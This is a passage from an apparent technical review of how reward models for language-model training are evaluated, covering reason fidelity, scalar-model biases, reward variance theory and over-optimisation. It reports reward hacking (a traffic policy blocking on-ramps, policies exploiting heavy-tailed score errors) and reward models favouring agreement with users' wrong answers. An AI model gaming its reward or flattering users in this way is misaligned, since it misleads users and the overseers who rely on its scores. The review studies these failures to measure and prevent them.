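| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, no training | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 | 51.0 | 64.1 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 | 55.9 | 64.8 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 | 60.2 | 67.2 |

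The cleanest comparison is between the two trained 8-billion-parameter reward models, whose accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points on each of the three benchmarks. R-Align's fidelity is 4 to 8 points higher, and the policy trained with it scores 2.1 points higher on average. Among the larger models, R-Align's policy leads by 2.3 points, but its reward model was also up to 3.9 points more accurate, so better reasons may not fully explain the lead.

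Higher fidelity did not always go with a better policy. Training on verdicts alone slightly raised the 8-billion-parameter reward model's fidelity on HelpSteer3, but its policy's average score fell from 58.1 to 57.6. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the policy's average rose from 59.1 to 59.4 even though the same training lowered fidelity. Lai and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so chance could explain gaps of this size. R-Align did not help on every test. The policy trained with its 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 26.9 on a test of following precise instructions, down from 32.0 before training.

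*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of the circularity by using reasons that people had written. The researchers split the HelpSteer3 annotators' comments into separate points and measured what share of them an evaluator's own reasons covered. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's coverage was almost 50% lower. In one example, where the task was to write advertisements with a limit of 100 characters, both models picked the response that people preferred. o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini gave the response credit for its statement that it was under the limit. Even the best models covered only about 40% of the human reasons.

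Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. Coverage fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Training on verdicts and reasons together raised coverage to 37%. Wang and colleagues then trained the same policy separately with each reward model and tested the results on Arena-Hard v2. Adding reasons raised the policy's creative-writing score from 62.0 to 69.1. Its score on difficult general prompts rose from 19.1 to 21.2, which is within the margin of error. The reward model that learned from reasons was also more accurate, at 82.0% against 75.7% on one benchmark, so the experiment shows that training on reasons helps but doesn't show whether it would still help if both reward models were equally accurate.

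Evaluators often reach the right verdict for unsound reasons, partly because a comparison has only two possible verdicts and they can easily be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right verdicts came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters. Such cases were very rare in mathematics, where flawed reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

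A model's written reasons don't always show what determined its verdict. The model may pick a winner first and justify it afterwards, so training it to write better reasons may not change how it picks.

### Shortcuts in scalar reward models

Scalar reward models give only a score, without reasons, but researchers can look for shortcuts by changing one feature of a response without changing whether it is correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five scalar reward models this way. Four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model, DeBERTa. They also tried to remove the first four biases in the table.

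| Bias | Finding | Did the correction work? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | DeBERTa favours long answers; several newer models penalise them | Yes |
| Expressed doubt | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average when the correct answer sounds unsure | Yes |
| Position | Choices depend on the order of the answer options | For three of the five models |
| Agreement with the user | Models side with a user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of questions | No |
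| Style | Scores correlate weakly with how typical the text is of particular language models | Not tried |

The length result shows that trying to remove one shortcut can create another. Developers had curated the newer models' training data so that the models would not favour long answers. On school mathematics problems, some of these models scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

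Agreement with the user is more worrying, because Fein and colleagues counted only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. Two of the models start from Llama 3.1 8B and do well on RewardBench 2, but one favored the user's wrong answer 31% of the time and the other 58%. A benchmark with few such prompts would barely distinguish them, but policies trained with them might turn out very differently if they talk to opinionated users.

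The correction works on the reward model's internal state, a list of numbers *h* from which the last layer computes the score. Fein and colleagues average this state over responses with the unwanted feature, such as wordy answers, and over matching responses without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *p*. They then remove the part of every state that lies along it:

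$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

The correction needs little data and no retraining. After the length correction, the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the correction raised the share of correct picks from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing the direction for agreement with the user didn't work, because the models also used it to detect when the user was right. Fein and colleagues did not train any policies on the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether the correction improves training.

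### Too little spread in the scores

A reward model can rank every pair correctly for sound reasons and still teach slowly if its scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this by the reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the responses that the policy π is likely to give to one prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

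Here *r̄*(*x*) is the policy's average reward on prompt *x*, and *y* and *y′* are two responses drawn independently from the policy. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy in the direction that raises its average reward fastest, called the gradient. For one prompt, the gradient is

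$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Each response changes the policy in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the policy changes slowly. Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad response equally often, and one parameter controls the balance between them. With scores of 1 and −1, the gradient is 0.5. With scores of 0.01 and −0.01, it is 0.005, a hundred times smaller, even though the good response still scores higher.

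A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it grew quickly. The main theorem of Razin and colleagues rules this out. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum ten times as long. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the gradient can also change only slowly. The policy's parameters then barely move, so nothing that depends on them can change quickly, including the reward model's score and the true quality of the responses. This holds however accurate the reward model is.

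They also prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve it, while some almost entirely inaccurate one improves it quickly. The inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher score than all the others, which it ranks in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, it can rank as few as 999 of the 499,500 pairs correctly, or 0.2%, but the policy soon learns to give the good response. This part of the theory assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response. The proof also concerns extreme cases. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve the policy quickly and others slowly, so the proof gives no reason to prefer an inaccurate one.

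### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a policy based on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preference and treated its scores as the "true" reward. They then trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels and varied the share of training pairs that were on-policy, meaning the policy generated both responses. The remaining pairs were off-policy, with responses from other models.

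A sixth reward model was the true reward with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the training prompts. This kept every ranking correct but left almost no spread in the scores on those prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
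| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

To make the variances comparable, they divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over responses to many prompts. Each model's total variance is then 1, so its reward variance is roughly the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg found that this within-prompt part of the score matters for choosing among responses to one prompt. Only about a quarter of the true reward's variance is within prompts.

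The policy trained on an artificial reward with perfect accuracy but low variance improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward. The result for the artificial reward is less surprising than it sounds, because the policy learned almost nothing from half the prompts. It confirms that low variance slows training, but it doesn't show how often real reward models have such low variance.

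Razin and colleagues correlated the properties of the six reward models with the rise in true reward after one epoch. They repeated this with a smaller policy, with different starting data and with a different model as the true reward. The table gives Pearson correlations, and its last column averages reward variance with both kinds of accuracy.

| Setting | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
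|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different starting data | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |

The correlation of 0.83 for reward variance fell to between 0.26 and 0.41 in the smaller policy. Because the 0.83 comes from only six reward models, its 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.98. Variance and accuracy together predicted the result better than variance alone in every setting, which makes sense because high variance only speeds up learning, while accuracy determines whether the policy learns the right thing. The negative correlations for accuracy may not be typical, because one of the six models was built to be accurate but to produce slow learning.

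Razin and colleagues still consider accuracy important. More accurate reward models usually protect better against a later decline in true quality, and in these experiments the policies trained with them typically reached the same true reward with less drift from the starting policy. For best-of-*n*, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters.

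Low variance has no simple fix. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but it also amplifies the noise in the gradient, which training has to estimate from a few sampled responses. In preliminary tests, this scaling did not change the trends. Training the reward model to separate responses more widely may work better. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) adds a term to the training loss of a learned cost model to widen the separation in this way.

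Generative reward models can also produce rewards that vary too little. In Lai and colleagues' training, each response receives +1 if it beats a reference response and −1 if it loses, so a policy that wins a share *p* of the time has a reward variance of 4*p*(1 − *p*). The variance is 1 when the policy wins half the time but only 0.19 when it wins 95% of the time. A reference response that is far too weak or too strong for the policy would therefore slow training, however accurate the evaluator is.

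### Agreement measured on the wrong responses

In the Pythia experiment, off-policy accuracy ranked the five trained reward models almost backwards. The model trained without on-policy pairs was the most accurate on other models' responses (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's own (58.7%). Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause a later decline in true quality. Most public benchmarks measure off-policy accuracy, because their responses come from a fixed collection of models.

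The experiment can't separate this cause from low reward variance, because adding on-policy pairs raised both on-policy accuracy and reward variance. It does show that on-policy accuracy is harder to achieve. Even the reward model trained entirely on the policy's own responses ranked only 66% of on-policy pairs correctly, probably in part because responses from one model tend to be similar in quality.

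Two other experiments changed the source of the reward model's training responses and found the same pattern. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), GPT-4.1 labelled pairs of responses either from the policy's starting model or from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The policy's win rate was 26.8% with the reward model trained on the starting model's responses and 22.4% with the one trained on Gemini's. Training on both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the score on a medical benchmark unchanged. The paper suggests that the extra pairs taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to the language-model judge, which was also GPT-4.1.

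*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained separate generative reward models on responses from a weaker model, a stronger model and the policy itself. Each became more accurate on held-out responses from its own source, but the two trained on other models' responses did not improve the policy.

A policy changes during training, so the responses it wrote at the start gradually become off-policy. Collecting new human labels after every change would be too expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes reweighting the old ones. If the current policy is 1.5 times as likely as the starting policy to write one response in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts three times as much when the reward model is refitted. Reweighting can't help with kinds of response that are missing from the old data.

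### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model scores one excellent response 1 and everything else −1. A policy that writes the excellent response half the time has a reward variance of 1 and learns quickly. The variance is only 0.004 for a policy that writes it once in a thousand attempts, so that policy learns slowly. A second reward model that favors a different excellent response could work well for the second policy but poorly for the first. Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the two policies start out equally good.

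They then trained several policies with four public reward models. The table shows the rise in true reward for three policies with about a billion parameters each, two of which had only supervised training.

| Reward model | Off-policy accuracy | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 80.2% | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 83.8% | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
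| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 86.0% | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 80.0% | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model came first for each policy. Off-policy accuracy can't predict this, because a reward model's off-policy accuracy is the same for every policy. On pairs of responses from Llama-3.2-1B, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B and RM-Tulu-V2-8B also had the same on-policy accuracy (73.7%), but RM-Tulu-V2-8B had the higher reward variance and raised the true reward by 0.320, compared with 0.278 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was the least accurate and did not come first for any policy.

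The evidence that the best reward model depends on the policy is weaker for larger policies. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first for all three policies tested with about 3 billion parameters, though for one of them its lead was well within the variation between runs. Changing the training algorithm also changed which reward model came first for Llama-3.2-1B, but the difference was again smaller than the variation between runs. So the best reward model can depend on the policy, but these experiments don't show that it usually does.

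Malik and colleagues found that reward models built from the policy's own model family train it better. One possible explanation, based on Razin and colleagues' theory, is that a reward model from another family may give similar scores to the responses the policy tends to write. Fein and colleagues, who studied biases in reward models, suggest another explanation, that reward models may favour the style of particular language models.

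### Errors that help

Not every ranking error harms training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, extend the theory of reward variance by asking which responses a policy moves towards. Several of them also worked on the earlier paper. In their simplest model, each response has an adjustable number that sets how likely the policy is to write it, and this number grows at the rate

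$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The excellent response's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, and the mediocre one's at 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37. The mediocre response's logit therefore grows about 26 times as fast, although its reward is lower. Soon the policy writes little else, the reward variance falls towards zero, and training stalls.

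A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1 would avoid this problem. Only the excellent response would then score above average, so the policy would move straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

They found a similar effect in a task where a program could check the answers. Each response had to meet two constraints, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start of training, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only for meeting both could teach it both. In other cases, half credit worked better.

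Other errors make little difference. A response that scores below the policy's average generally does not become more likely, so its exact score hardly matters. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy, in which a wrongly ranked pair is an error only if the rejected response scores at or above the policy's average. For example, if the preferred response scores −0.5, the rejected one −0.2 and the policy averages 0.3, the pair is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy.

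They tested this measure by training four small policies with each of 13 reward models, three times each, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in true reward better than ordinary accuracy. Accuracy measured on the training prompts also predicted the rise better than accuracy measured on RewardBench 2. But giving less weight to pairs the policy was unlikely to write did not reliably improve the predictions, so such pairs are probably not the main reason accuracy predicts so poorly.

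Two papers extend the idea of reward variance to other training methods. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to DPO. *Learning from Failures* (2026) studies a method that learns from failed responses as well as successful ones. It proves that, under certain conditions, reward variance sets a lower bound on the method's expected gain over imitating only the successes. This complements the result of Razin and colleagues, who show that low variance guarantees slow progress but not that high variance guarantees fast progress.

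None of this yet gives developers a reliable way to choose a reward model before training a policy. In experiments by Shang and colleagues, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the rise in true reward stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy they tried, and in some settings it was negative. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in how the reward models rank by the rise in true reward.

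## What happens to the agreement once a policy is trained against it?

A reward model's agreement with people usually weakens as a policy trains against it. If the reward model's errors are mild and random, quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the reward. If a few errors are huge, or if some kind of bad response scores highly, quality can peak and then fall while the reward keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses restores much of the lost agreement, at least in experiments that use a larger reward model in place of human raters.

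The agreement weakens because a correlation is an average over the responses on which researchers measured it, and training changes the mix of responses. High-scoring responses become more common, including those the reward model overrates. An unchanged reward model can therefore correlate strongly with human ratings at the start of training and weakly at the end.

### The simplest case

Best-of-*n* is the easiest form of optimisation to analyse. If scores and true quality are jointly normal within a prompt, with correlation *r*, then picking the top scorer of *n* responses raises quality by

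$$\text{gain}=r\,M_n$$

standard deviations, where *M*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* independent standard normal draws. *M*ₙ is 1.77 for 16 responses and grows very slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives √(2 log *n*) as its upper limit.

| Responses sampled | *M*ₙ | Gain if *r* = 0.47 | Gain if *r* = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.10 | 0.63 |
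| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

The two correlations are the pooled and within-prompt figures for Landesberg's judge. A developer who mistakenly used the pooled figure would expect a gain of 0.83 from best-of-16, but the formula gives 0.48 with the within-prompt figure. A judge with the higher correlation would need only four responses to produce the same gain as a judge with the lower correlation choosing from 16.

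A similar formula holds for reinforcement learning, where how far a policy has moved is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses. Under the same normality assumptions, a policy that moves by a KL divergence of *K* in the most efficient direction gains *r*√(2*K*) in quality.

The reward overstates the improvement even in this simple case, because the winning response's score is 1.77 standard deviations above average, while its quality is only *r* times as far above average. But quality never falls in this case, however hard the developer optimises.

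### Rare responses and extreme errors

Now suppose that *r* is 0.47 and one response in 1,000 is nonsensical, with a score 5 standard deviations above average and a quality 2 standard deviations below. Including these responses lowers the correlation only to 0.45. A best-of-16 sample includes one 1.6% of the time, so the gain from best-of-16 falls from 0.83 to 0.79 standard deviations. A best-of-1,000 sample includes one 63% of the time, and it is picked whenever it appears, so the average pick is 0.70 standard deviations worse than a random response.

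*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-*n* can return only what the starting policy already writes, so finding a rare exploit takes many samples. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, once the policy finds an exploit, each update makes it more common in the next batch. Real exploits can be quite ordinary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

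Random errors can do similar damage if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a score is the sum of quality, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an independent error large enough that the score's correlation with quality is 0.47. If the error is normal, a response that scores 10 has an expected quality of 2.2, and one that scores 20 has an expected quality of 4.4. If the error has the same variance but follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, the expected qualities are about 0.4 and 0.2. A normal error of 10 is so improbable that part of a high score must come from quality. With heavy tails, a single enormous error is a more likely explanation, and expected quality falls back toward the average as high scores rise further.

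Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average quality of responses scoring above a threshold returns to the starting policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error is light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound instead.

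They also showed that a penalty on KL divergence offers little protection against heavy tails. If the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³, a policy that produces such a score with probability 10/*t*, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 15. Its KL divergence from the original policy is 0.15 at *t* = 1,000 and only 0.0003 at *t* = 1,000,000. The policy gets a large reward while barely changing, but it is no more useful than before.

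Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. Scores for ordinary responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings of tokens that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of 13, which is very little for that much divergence. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, though scores alone can't prove it. Kwa and colleagues also say that the independence their reassuring theorem requires probably fails in practice.

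*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) simulated best-of-*n* with up to 512 candidates at six levels of correlation between reward-model scores and true quality. When the reward model's errors were normally distributed, quality kept rising as *n* increased. When the errors followed a *t*-distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom, quality peaked and then fell at every level of correlation. A higher correlation shifted the downturn and made it smaller but did not remove it. Normal errors also caused a downturn when they were larger for bad responses than for good ones. One simulated reward model failed even though it ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

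A benchmark can easily miss such failures because pairwise accuracy averages over all scores, while nearly half of best-of-64's picks come from the top 1%. Gui and colleagues recommend checking whether the top-scoring responses are better than average. This check needs labelled data but works on any scale of scores.

When they applied this check to the correctness data of Frick and colleagues, failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. This is encouraging for best-of-*n* at modest *n*, but each prompt had only 32 responses, so they couldn't test larger *n*. The result is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning, which can reach responses that 32 samples from the starting policy would never include.

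### The over-optimisation curve

Stiennon and colleagues saw over-optimisation with human labelers in 2020. Light optimisation improved their summaries, but after heavy optimisation the labelers tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower. Using human labelers to measure quality at every stage of optimisation would have taken an enormous number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

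With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed one curve for best-of-*n* and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own α and β. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Halving β would double the peak gain and quadruple the KL divergence where it occurs. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1).

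Gao and colleagues found the best-of-*n* formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies were more robust. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. If so, agreement on the starting policy's responses predicts robustness, at least among reward models built in the same way, but developers choose between reward models that differ in much more than size and data.

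Policy size mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started higher, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in quality mainly to the shift in responses. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers that are too long. Normally distributed noise can't explain the downturn, because quality would still always rise with the reward.

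### What later work has confirmed and revised

The shape of the curve has held up well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO. With quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. These methods train no separate reward model, so over-optimisation doesn't require one. Gao and colleagues gave the KL divergence of best-of-*n* as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, but this turned out to be only an upper bound.

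Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of *K* can raise quality by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and *p* is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The data and the drift each impose a ceiling, and the lower one applies. A developer should therefore let the policy drift further only as the logarithm of the dataset grows. With *p* = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data ceiling by just 38%.

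Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in line with √log *M*, which explained 95% to 99% of its variation. Log *M* fitted the smallest proxy about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern held with a third of the labels flipped at random, which matters because human labels are noisy too. But the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses and never trained a policy, so nobody yet knows whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning.

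All these curves show agreement with a gold standard that is itself a model. In similar experiments, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024, *Correlated Proxies*) did not train a policy directly on the gold model because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. A rising gold score therefore does not prove that quality is rising, and the curves may miss errors that the gold model and its proxies share.

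### What a correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of a loss of correlation. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy did. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as the cars drive as people do. A policy trained to maximise average speed blocks the motorway's on-ramps, which speeds up traffic on the motorway but prevents the cars on the ramps from ever arriving.

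They prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}-1\right]$$

Each Δ is a change in average reward, and each σ is a standard deviation under the starting policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy. The bound holds for any kind of error, heavy-tailed or not, as long as the trained policy produces only outputs that the starting policy could also produce.

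Because the bound is so general, its guarantee is weak. Suppose the scores for a single prompt are normally distributed, the correlation is 0.47, and training raises the average score by half a standard deviation with as little KL divergence as possible. Then χ² is 0.28, and the bound guarantees a gain in quality of 0.06 standard deviations, whereas the gain would be 0.24 if the errors were also normal. If training raises the score by a full standard deviation, χ² is 1.72 and the bound guarantees nothing. A correlation measured before training therefore guarantees a gain in quality only while the policy stays very close to where it started.

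Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one on the square root of χ², and making it stronger when the correlation is weaker. If the policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely as before, that response contributes log 1,000, or 6.9, to the average that defines KL divergence, but 999 to the average that defines χ². The new penalty is therefore much larger for responses that the starting policy almost never wrote.

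In their language-model experiment, the starting policy had a gold score of 16.4. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.2. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and the best χ² penalty to 16.9, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The experiment supports using some penalty much more than it supports χ² in particular. The researchers used gold scores to choose the strength of each penalty, and a developer would need human ratings to do the same.

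A reward model with low average error can also lead to a bad policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues proved that a low enough error on the training distribution does guarantee a good optimised policy. But for any fixed error, however small, some realistic training distributions still allow a very bad policy, and penalties for drift don't remove the problem in general.

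This is because, if the average error on the training responses is ε, the error on a response with probability *p* can be as large as ε/*p*. An average error of 0.001 allows an error of 1,000 on a response that occurs once in a million. The guarantee requires training data that covers every possible response and an average error that is small compared with the probability of the rarest one. This is achievable when there are few possible actions, but free text has far too many possible responses. The error also stays limited if the policy never makes any response more than *W* times as likely as it was in the training data, since the policy's average error is then at most *W*ε.

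### Testing for over-optimisation in advance

Since neither a correlation nor an average error offers much of a guarantee, a developer might prefer to measure over-optimisation directly. Wen and colleagues had already warned that accuracy alone may not fully reflect it. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, fit the best-of-*n* formula of Gao and colleagues to both the true reward, *f*, and the reward model's own score, *g*, and define the degree of over-optimisation as

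$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where *x* is the square root of the KL divergence and *k* is the end of the measured range. A γ of 0 means that the reward and the truth rise together.

They measured γ for 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. γ was strongly related to results from both best-of-64 and PPO, with an *r*² above 0.7 for PPO. The PPO result is better evidence, because γ is itself computed from best-of-*n* results and so is partly bound to match best-of-64 on the same problems.

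Computing γ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that predicts it with less computation. They compared 16 designs, which differed in where the right and wrong solutions came from and how many there were.

| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | *r*² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, by a person | One, by an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by a random model | 0.82 |
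| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, the same GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, by random models | 0.92 |
| Three, by random models | Three, by random models | 0.94 |

These figures are for one of the two policies, and the other showed a similar pattern. The first design, which the benchmark RewardBench uses, predicted almost nothing. One reason is that the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones by length. Adding more solutions helped only when they came from different models.

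Kim and colleagues nevertheless warn against designing a benchmark only to predict γ. The designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design with an *r*² of about 0.9 for γ reached only 0.74 for PPO, while another reached more than 0.83. They compare this with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, and recommend using γ to check a benchmark. The advice is sensible, but the evidence that PPO prediction gets worse is weak. With 14 reward models, the 95% interval around an *r*² of 0.74 runs from about 0.37 to 0.91, so the gap between the two designs could easily be chance.

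Such a gap has a plausible explanation, though. The tests that best predicted γ gave credit only if every right solution outscored every wrong one. PPO can still learn from a reward model that gets most of those comparisons right, so a score that counts each comparison separately may suit it better.

### Watching the reward during training

Over-optimisation does not always happen within an ordinary training run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's rewards with an answer key on all 25,600 responses that a small policy wrote over 100 training steps. The judge's reward is its estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy never learned to inflate it. The judge's probabilities were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the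 same model. But 100 steps is a short run, and questions with an answer key leave less room for exploitation than requests where quality is a matter of taste.

A developer can also try to keep the policy in regions where the reward model is accurate. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model's accuracy during training was related to the size of the policy's gradient, so they steered training towards regions where the gradient is small. This raised the policy's win rate, as judged by a GPT model.

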